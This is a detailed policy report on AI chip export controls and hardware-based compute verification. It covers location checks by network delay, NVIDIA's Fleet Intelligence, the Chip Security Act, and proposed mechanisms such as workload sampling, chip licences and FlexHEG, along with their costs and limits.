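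Some of this is happening. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The research firm TrendForce forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of sales in China in 2026, up from 45% the year before. The share seems lower in IDC's figures, since NVIDIA still had 34% in the first half. DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei chips, Singh reports.

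But the Chinese government also wants its companies to use domestic chips, and it already had long-term plans for self-sufficiency, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes. When the United States allowed H200 sales, China held up the imports. If American controls were the main reason for the shift to domestic chips, loosening them should have brought more of NVIDIA's business back. The controls may have started the shift, but more sales licences now seem unlikely to slow Huawei much.

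The cost to NVIDIA has so far been modest. A $50 billion market would equal about 11% of its annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that quarterly revenue still doubled in a year. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the remote-access rule could remove $44 billion to $62 billion from NVIDIA's data-centre revenue next year. NVIDIA expects no effect on its total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That argument holds only while chips are scarce. Losing Chinese developers to rival software could cost NVIDIA more in the long run.

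### What would have happened without them?

China's computing power has grown despite the export controls. *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports an estimate by IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur that it will nearly double in 2026. The controls can therefore have worked only by slowing this growth, and nobody can observe how fast it would have been without them.

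Money might explain much of the remaining gap. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies will spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's major companies. Even with unrestricted access to chips, Chinese companies might have bought far fewer than American ones. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) names both computing power and capital as limits on Chinese developers. The two limits are hard to separate, because companies that can't buy the best chips have less reason to raise money for data centres.

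The case that the controls matter is strongest for manufacturing equipment and memory. Without EUV machines and enough HBM, Huawei can't easily replace the chips NVIDIA is not allowed to sell. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the total computing power of its chips would fall from 4% of NVIDIA's to 2%, because NVIDIA is improving its chips so quickly. Without the controls, China would probably still be trying to make its own chips, but it would have better machines and memory.

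Military use is harder to judge, because none of the estimates of smuggled or rented computing shows how much of it the Chinese military uses.

### Has anyone used the lead for safety?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, and so should make that lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that without one, fear of China becomes a permanent reason not to regulate, because any lead can seem too small.

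A lead of 6.5 months could allow American developers some delay. If they paused, Chinese developers might match their existing models in about that time, but would probably take longer to overtake them because they would have no better model to distil. Anthropic's argument for a larger lead is therefore reasonable in principle, though the company would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

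No government or developer has publicly shown that it slowed down because the controls had given it enough of a lead. A pause alone would not show this, because a company might pause for another reason, such as an accident. A commitment to slow down once the lead reached a stated size would be better evidence, but the people Qian spoke to could not name one.

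## Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip can prove that it is within a certain distance of a server, and that distance is often short enough to show which country the chip is in. It can do this only while it is running and connected to a network, and the proof is worthless if someone has copied the chip's secret key. Governments want such checks because smugglers often import chips legally into one country and then reship them to China. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

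### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based location verification needs a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place. The server picks a random number it has never used before, sends it to the chip and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a key tied to its identity, as it does in attestation, and sends back the signature. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature on a new number shows that this particular chip answered and that nobody prepared the answer in advance.

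Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond. They have to travel there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 2 ms therefore places the chip within 200 km of the server. *5G CATS* (2026) uses the same conversion, about 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time. The speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, gives a more cautious limit of 300 km.

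Real replies take longer than the formula assumes, because cables don't run straight, network equipment holds data in queues and the chip needs time to sign. If a chip is 50 km away but its reply takes 6 ms, the server can conclude only that the chip is within 600 km. Delay can't make a distant chip look near, because the signal still has to cover the distance. A slow reply proves little, so the server should send many challenges and use the fastest reply.

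The network therefore determines how precise the check can be. *5G CATS* reports that honest replies over an ordinary 5G connection took about 27 to 57 ms. A time limit that lets all of them pass leaves 30 ms of slack, which corresponds to about 3,000 km. In simulation, a 5G service designed for short delays cut the variation to 2.6 ms, or 260 km. Data centres normally have fibre connections, whose delays should vary less than those of mobile ones.

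The precision a regulator needs depends on how far the server is from the places it must rule out. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply to a server in Singapore within 13 ms would rule out Hainan even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out China.

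A second landmark narrows the region, because the chip must lie inside both circles. Suppose two servers 600 km apart get replies in 4 ms and 3 ms. The chip is then within 400 km of one and 300 km of the other. The circles overlap in a region 100 km wide and about 355 km long, which has less than a tenth of the smaller circle's area.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of this method on a cloud GPU. The round-trip times were consistent with the GPU's true location and ruled out nine of 11 false locations at data centres around the world. The other two also fitted the times, so a false claim can pass the test. The method also depends on knowing where the landmarks are. One of the 169 landmarks that responded had the wrong location on record, and the researchers had to discard its impossibly fast result.

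*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that some methods calculate a single most likely position instead of a region. A point is easier to use, but it depends on assumptions about how fast the network normally is, so a region that certainly contains the chip is better evidence for enforcement.

### The H100 demonstrations

Developers have demonstrated a prototype of delay-based checks on NVIDIA's H100. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) call the prototype "rudimentary" and don't report its accuracy. Transformer reports that the prototype's landmarks were ordinary Google Cloud servers, which suggests a working system would not need a special network.

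Supporters of location checks disagree about how precise they are. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, claims country-level precision. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for compulsory checks, puts it at about 50 miles (80 km). That would require a round trip of 0.8 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign. This may be possible with a landmark in the same city, but the figure is an advocate's claim, not a test result, so country-level precision is the safer assumption.

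A chip that is switched off can't respond. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers usually divert them, according to Transformer. The only sign of a missing chip may be that it never responds, so somebody has to keep a register of which chips should be responding and from where.

The signature is still an improvement on checking labels. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers with copied labels and serial numbers. A replica has no key, so it could not have signed a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when a result looks wrong.

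### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced maintenance software that customers could choose to install to monitor the power use, temperature, errors and workload of their GPUs. The company said the software could read this information but not change how a GPU worked, and that its GPUs had no tracking hardware or kill switches. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* cites a Reuters report that the software could also show which country a chip was in.

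NVIDIA made the product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). A small program called an agent runs on each server and sends readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that others can examine it. The service also checks drivers and firmware, and can use attestation to confirm a GPU's identity. Customers can view their chips by "compute zone", which NVIDIA defines as a group of servers enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says the software can also estimate a chip's location from network delays.

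Jacobs observed in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the first version of the software was unlikely to stop much smuggling, because operators could decline to install it. NVIDIA has since made it compulsory for some customers. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in South-East Asia had to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies would use the software to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where.

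NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small part of NVIDIA's sales, since Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000. The new requirement will increase the number of GPUs covered, but it applies only to cloud companies. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country, and such a buyer may disappear before anyone can check on it.

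Much also depends on how NVIDIA applies the requirement. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company has given no start date and has not explained how it will verify locations during an audit. NVIDIA has not announced penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Tom's Hardware adds that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. NVIDIA says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

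### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported AI chips. The original Senate bill, on the U.S. Congress website, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for covered chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed text for the annual defence bill that allowed a year and a wider choice of methods.

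Under the June text, each advanced AI chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had diverted it to a country of concern. The mechanism could be a delay check or a regular on-site audit. If an American company kept continuous control of the chips, its signed statement that none were missing could be enough. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and buyers.

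The department would report to Congress within 210 days, publish draft rules within 270 and finish them within a year. If a check failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, the rules could allow the company time to repair any fault and then require it to tell BIS. The department could also keep a record of every chip's location and current user. It could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification.

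The June text states that it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area), or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. This is weaker than a ban, and another clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. CAIS Action Fund therefore overstates the text when it claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

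As of 4 December 2026, the act was close to becoming law, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill containing it. The Senate's version of the bill included the act in November, according to The Korea Times. Eastland reports that lawmakers have since cleared the act for the final bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts. Unnamed people familiar with the talks said negotiators had made few changes, but Congress had not released the text, so the details could differ from the June version.

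### Objections to location checks

Cost is probably the weakest objection. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware work at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Even the higher figure is only about the price of 500 H200s. But these estimates don't include staff to investigate failed checks. If a million chips took part and network faults made one in 1,000 fail, someone would have to look into 1,000 cases, and BIS already lacks the money for its existing work.

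Industry groups also called the technology untested and asked for a full technical review before Congress required it. NVIDIA has made that position harder to defend by requiring customers to use its own software. But only a large deployment can show how often the check fails for chips that are where their owners say they are, so the groups were right that a prototype isn't enough evidence.

**Privacy** depends on the design. A delay check needs only a signed reply and doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that reveals even less, in which the chip measures the delay itself and reports only that it is in a permitted region. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including how busy each GPU is. CAIS Action Fund responds to privacy concerns by saying that companies already gather such data and that the government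 would hear only about suspected diversion. But the June text would also let Commerce record where every exported chip is and who has it.

**A new point of attack** is a reasonable concern for any program that runs on thousands of servers and reports to an outside service. Supporters answer that a location check needs no new hardware, because chips already have attestation, and that NVIDIA's agent can't turn a GPU off. These limits reduce the damage an intruder could do, but a security flaw in the agent might still give them access to the server it runs on. The central register would also be valuable to spies, because it would show where the world's largest AI clusters are.

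Buyers' distrust may be the most serious commercial risk. China's regulator cited American demands for tracking when it questioned NVIDIA about the H20, and customers elsewhere may also prefer a supplier that doesn't report to Washington. CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks could increase exports, because the United States could safely sell to countries it now restricts. Accepting checks in return for easier access would benefit Malaysia or Singapore, where many buyers now need a licence. So far this is only a possibility, because the June text calls for Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms but doesn't require any loosening.

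**Older chips** are harder to cover. TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This seems to be a limit of Fleet Intelligence, since the H100 has a suitable key and developers used the chip for their prototype. Owners of chips that have already been smuggled have no reason to install an update. The act would not apply to an installed chip unless someone exported or transferred it again.

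Auditors could use other methods for older chips and for data centres with no outside connection. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The disruption should be small, since operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s.

Keeping the keys secret matters most, because a signature identifies a chip only if no other machine can produce it. The owner has unlimited physical access to the chip, and researchers have already extracted attestation keys from server processors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key, which would have to wait for new hardware. A determined owner can evade location checks, but Avellar and Grunewald argue the checks are still worthwhile if they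 make smuggling more expensive.

### A permitted location and a forbidden user

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip remotely, or for what. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, and the check will correctly place every chip in Malaysia. The three sites in Johor that hold most of the overseas capacity linked to Chinese tenants could pass every check. Avellar and Grunewald treat the location of the chips, the identity of their users and the purpose of the work as separate things to verify. BIS's remote-access rule depends on who the users are and, for recommender systems, on the purpose of the work, so an auditor would need the data centre's customer records and some evidence of what the chips had been computing.

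## Can chips show or limit what they are used for?

Today's chips can give limited evidence of what they have been used for. Nobody has yet built a chip that could prove to a rival government how much training it had done, or enforce an agreed limit. Proposed features of this kind, known as hardware-enabled mechanisms, range from reports, which cloud companies could send now, to chips sealed in tamper-resistant boxes.

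*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working system or prototype, and a "near-term" one needs only engineering work. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and nobody has a clear plan for building a "speculative" one. The ratings are Ansari's own judgments based on published work, not a survey of engineers.

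### Usage reports from data centres

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. They need this information for billing and maintenance, and a regulator could ask for a summary. Ansari rates such reports as ready to deploy now. The reports don't reveal a customer's code, but software can often infer the type of work from them. In tests that Ansari cites, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

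That accuracy is less useful if the jobs a regulator cares about are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are large training runs, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of the training runs and 95% of the other jobs. It will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one alert in six will be correct. Researchers have not systematically tested how well classifiers work when a customer tries to disguise a job. Monitoring power use can also produce false alarms, because a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run. Ansari found no published rate for these false alarms.

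A government can also punish a cloud company on its own territory for false reports, but it has much less power over one abroad. A developer that owns its chips would be reporting on itself.

### Signed logs of workloads

Attestation, in which a developer's hardware signs a log of each job, could make such reports harder to fake. The log would record which program ran, which data it used and how many operations it performed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) names two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are building software to produce credible training records with existing confidential computing.

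*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how chips could combine their logs without revealing the details. Each chip would attach a signed receipt to its results, recording how many operations produced them, and the next chip would add its own operations to the total. If three chips contributed 2 × 10^20, 3 × 10^20 and 4 × 10^20 FLOP, the final receipt could show only that the result took less than 10^21 FLOP.

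Receipts could also help a developer show that it has not carried out a forbidden run. The developer would account for all the time on all its chips, and the amount left unexplained would limit the size of any hidden run. In 30 days, 10,000 chips doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s each perform about 10^25 FLOP. If receipts accounted for 95% of that, the unexplained 5% would take 16 years to add up to 10^26 FLOP. With a million chips, the unexplained 5% would reach that total in about two months, so the largest developers would have to keep the most exact accounts.

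Ansari says that signed logs good enough for regulators still require R&D, partly because NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't support jobs on several GPUs. It now does, but Ansari's conclusion still seems right, because the largest training runs use thousands of chips and the TEE.fail attack showed that a machine's owner can forge part of the attestation.

### Recomputing samples of declared work

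Inspectors can test a log by repeating some of the work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a full inspection system around this idea:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly pauses the job and copies the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It also saves a hash, or short fingerprint, of those weights where the owner can't change it.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, the random seed and regular copies of the whole model, called checkpoints.
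3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the saved hashes. The owner has to produce a transcript that explains each hash.
4. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the transcript, repeat the training from the checkpoint at the start of each stretch and compare the result with the checkpoint at the end.

Each chip holds only a piece of a large model, but even one piece contains millions of numbers. It should be very hard to invent a different training run that produces exactly those numbers. Once inspectors accept a transcript of the training run, they can use it to check rules on the amount of compute, the training data or the finished model's abilities.

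The repeated training may not match exactly, because chips can round the same calculation differently. Inspectors would therefore accept a result if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the declared checkpoint, W′ is the recomputed one and ε is a small tolerance. A larger tolerance makes a false transcript easier to pass off as true. Training software that adds numbers in a fixed order, like ByteDance's, would allow a smaller one.

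Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would check only a sample. If 10% of the stretches were false, checking 44 stretches at random would find at least one false one with probability 1 − 0.9^44, or about 99%. In a run of 1,000 stretches, this would take 4.4% of the original compute. Inspectors would probably miss a transcript with only one or two false stretches. Researchers have already produced false transcripts that pass earlier versions of the test, and Shavit leaves a reliable version as an open problem. Ansari also rates this method "requires R&D".

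The pauses could also slow training. Shavit assumes that each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, which means 1,000 pauses a day in a cluster of 10,000 chips. If each pause took 1.5 seconds, about the normal time to move 70 GB between a GPU and its host, and all the other chips had to wait, the cluster would lose 1.7% of its time. A cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 17%. Chips in the larger cluster could each save weights less often, because a large run involves more chips that might hold evidence.

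### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Suppose that 5% of an owner's chips took part in an undeclared run and inspectors pick 100 chips at random. The probability that they find at least one of the chips involved is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

The result depends on the share of chips involved and hardly on the owner's total. If 5% of the chips were involved, a sample of 100 works about as well for an owner with a million chips as for one with 10,000. Smaller shares need much larger samples.

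| Share of chips in the run | Chance that a sample of 100 finds one | Sample needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 90 |
| 1% | 63% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 4,603 |

The 99.4% figure relies on four assumptions:

- The register lists every chip.
- The choice is truly random, and the owner can't replace a chip between its selection and its inspection.
- Every chip in the run holds a record of it. At one record every ten days, about 95% of chips would have at least one after 30 days, which lowers the result only slightly, to 99.2%.
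- Inspectors recognise the record as evidence. If they did so on only half of the chips involved, the chance would be 92%.

The register matters most, because inspectors could not find a run that took place entirely on unlisted chips, however many listed chips they checked.

Inspectors would often have months to find a large run. On 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

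10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 289 days

Monthly inspections would give inspectors nine chances to catch a run on 10,000 chips. Even if those were 1% of the owner's million chips, nine samples of 100 would have a 99.99% chance of including at least one of them. Records from early in the run prove less because the run would not yet have crossed the limit. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs that reach twice the limit, and suggests that inspectors who want to act sooner set a lower limit of their own. With 100,000 chips, the run takes 29 days, so inspectors might find the evidence only after the model was finished and someone had copied it.

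Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide system. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a 10^25 FLOP run within 30 days of its end with 90% probability would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. But chip production has grown quickly. Assuming the same chip speed, the system would need about 600 inspectors to cover just the 26 million accelerators that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027. Raising the limit to 10^26 FLOP would cut that to about 60.

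### Recording the traffic between chips

Shavit's records come from the chip itself, so inspectors have to trust its firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest a separate device that monitors the data going in and out of the chip. One option is to modify the network interface controller, the component that connects a server's chips to other servers, so that it can check, encrypt and sign the traffic. Companies other than the chip's designer might be able to make such a device and fit it to existing accelerators.

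Network traffic should reveal a lot about what chips are being used for. Chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering separate users' questions. A recorder on the network would miss traffic within one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, but a single rack is too slow for this to matter much. At 40% of their peak 8-bit rate, 72 Rubin chips would need over six years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

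Ansari doesn't rate such recorders separately. A related idea is an on-chip counter that records how many operations the chip has performed. The H100 already has counters for operations and link traffic, but engineers designed them for debugging programs, not to resist an owner who wants to falsify the count. Tamper-resistant counters still require R&D.

The hardware could also limit communication between chips. Under "fixed set" proposals, a chip would communicate quickly with an approved group of chips and slowly with all others, for example at less than 1 gigabyte a second. Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative. They are also becoming less useful as developers find training methods that need less communication. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents.

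### Licences that a chip must renew

A regulator or manufacturer could send each chip a signed licence for a certain amount of work. The chip would check the signature and count down the allowance as it worked. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until it received another licence. A fresh random number, as in location checks, would stop anyone from reusing an old licence.

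Petrie and Aarne think new firmware might add a simple version to existing chips, probably with a lot of help from the manufacturer. Chipmakers have already sold products with similar controls. Shavit notes that NVIDIA used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers can pay to unlock.

Building the check into the silicon would make it harder to remove. Ansari describes one design with thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential circuit. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger to withstand physical attacks.

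A 30-day licence for 10,000 chips would cover about 10^25 FLOP, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need nine renewals, and the regulator could ask for records before each one. RAND describes a scheme in which a chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired, leaving an owner of 10,000 chips with the computing power of 100. This would stop a large training run, but it would also stop nearly all of customers' other work on those chips.

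### FlexHEG

The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and two co-authors describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip and its memory would be sealed in a secure enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign receipts for the work and, if its owner or a group of governments wished, block work that broke a rule. Its design would be public so that rival states could look for hidden functions.

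If sensors detected someone breaking into the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by burning out tiny fuses inside it. Petrie and Aarne explain that the protection needed depends on the use. To verify past work, the enclosure only has to show afterwards that someone opened it. To guarantee future behaviour, it has to disable the chip before the intruder gains control, because an owner who breaks an agreement openly has no reason to hide the damage.

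In Dalrymple's original plan, the chips would have enforced the rules alone, and no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. Dalrymple and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't distinguish a search for software flaws meant to repair them from one meant to exploit them. There is also no reliable way to stop a later update from adding surveillance. Early devices would need occasional inspections too, and inspectors would need a register of owners.

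FlexHEG is still only a design. Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated it or tested it against physical attacks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also calls it conceptual and recommends developing licences and fixed sets in parallel to reduce risks sooner. Petrie and Aarne had wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that building the hardware into leading chips would take one to four years, and that replacing older chips in the most advanced AI work would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers started in December 2026, the process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Devices added to existing chips could arrive sooner but would be easier to detach.

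The table compares the proposals, along with two others that could support them.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Usage reports | Existing cloud records | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Access to buildings and chips | Currently deployable |
| Signed workload logs | Confidential computing across a whole cluster | Requires R&D |
| Recomputed training samples | Firmware that records weights, and a trusted cluster | Requires R&D |
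| Operation counters | Tamper-resistant circuits | Requires R&D |
| Link limits built into chips | New chips | Speculative |
| Licences enforced by the chip | New firmware or circuits | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG receipts | A guarantee processor and secure enclosure | Requires R&D |
| Approval of each large run by several states | Chips that require several signatures | Speculative |

### Domestic rules and international agreements

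A government regulating companies at home can demand records, enter buildings and impose fines, so usage reports, identity checks on customers and inspections may be enough. Signed logs would add a way to check the compute figures that developers report. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures.

Rival states need stronger evidence, and most of the mechanisms that could provide it are among the least developed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to the proposal because the two sides don't trust each other. Shavit cites a precedent in nuclear arms control, where Russia accepted random American inspections of its missiles in return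 for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* includes a model of when such an agreement would last. It holds if a state that cheats has at most a 75% chance of winning the race before the others respond, if racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning is worth less than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If the present balance is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, then cheating is worth

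0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

which is almost the same as complying. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2. Nobody can measure these values, but the calculation shows why evidence has to arrive while other states can still respond.

### The request for tools to pace AI

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to control it. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't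 call for a pause. The letter also doesn't endorse any of the mechanisms described here.

Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably to the letter. Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly.

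Shavit's scheme would meet only part of the request, because it is designed to detect large training runs. AI research also includes many smaller experiments, and automated research would use a lot of compute to run finished models. Accounting for all of a developer's chip time would cover this work better, but it would show how much compute the research used without showing how much progress it made.

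FlexHEG would probably arrive too late if the letter is right about how close companies are to automating research. For the next few years, governments would have to rely mainly on usage reports and inspections, perhaps with new firmware. These work best within one country, which fits the proposal by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, to start with American rules and extend them abroad later. They argue that this would also slow Chinese developers, because the American models available to distil or steal would be less capable.

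### Hidden chips, older chips and small jobs

Inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about, such as those smuggled into China. 10,000 H100s in one place could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 289 days. Many older chips also lack the security features that Shavit's scheme needs. Shavit accepts that inspectors can't reliably detect runs small enough to be done on these unmonitored chips.

Supporters reply that governments can count new chips as they leave the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips, and older chips matter less as faster ones replace them. This is a good answer for future production if every country with such factories takes part. China, for example, would have to admit inspectors to the factories that make Huawei's accelerators.

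Hardware checks are harder to apply to small jobs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that such checks could make models with published weights safer without restricting access. But it also cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training for less than $0.20. Many published models can also run on consumer hardware that has no such checks.

### When the owner is a state

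A state that owns the chips can spend years attacking their protections. Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but argues that most such attacks leave damage an inspector could see. Ansari argues that even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, so the protections only need to make tampering detectable, not impossible. Inspectors would then need to find only one altered chip in their sample.

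TEE.fail weakens this reply because the attack extracted a signing key by probing a memory module, without opening the processor. FlexHEG would prevent this by keeping the memory inside the enclosure, but the memory in today's servers is exposed. Ansari considers tampering during design or manufacture the more serious threat, since one hidden change could affect every chip of a type. Public designs and tests of sample chips would help, but they can't rule out such tampering.

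### Keeping models secret

Developers will not want to show inspectors their weights or training methods, and a rival state might use inspections to steal them. In Shavit's scheme, the owner first hands over only hashes, and later loads the real data onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats parts of the training and reports whether the checks succeeded. FlexHEG receipts would reveal even less, if the chip could check the rule automatically.

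A chip can't automatically check a vague rule, such as one requiring a model to be "safe". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that an inspector could instead study detailed records in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. This would protect the weights, but an expert could easily remember a new training method. Both sides would also have to agree on who builds the trusted cluster, because a hidden circuit in it could leak the data or falsify the result.

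### Who could turn the chips off?

Whoever can refuse a licence can stop a company's or a country's work, which invites political abuse and sabotage by hackers. Ansari rates remote disabling as technically needing R&D but politically speculative, because countries that import chips are unlikely to accept it.

The best reply is that verification doesn't require an off switch. FlexHEG devices could just issue receipts, and other states could respond to violations with sanctions or other usual measures. If states wanted the devices to enforce rules, they could permanently protect certain uses or let chips with expired licences keep running small jobs. The tamper response would also be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

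States would still have to decide who holds the signing keys. If only the manufacturer or the American government held them, other countries would depend on that holder's goodwill. Requiring several states to sign would spread the power but could block urgent security updates. Suppose five states held keys and each had an independent 10% chance of refusing an update. If all five had to sign, the update would fail 41% of the time. If any three signatures were enough, it would fail less than 1% of the time, but three states could then impose rules on the other two. Ansari found no prototype of shared control and no settled plan for cases where a party doesn't respond.

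Shared keys also can't constrain a state that makes its own chips, because it can start making chips without the mechanism. The other members would still need to monitor its factories.
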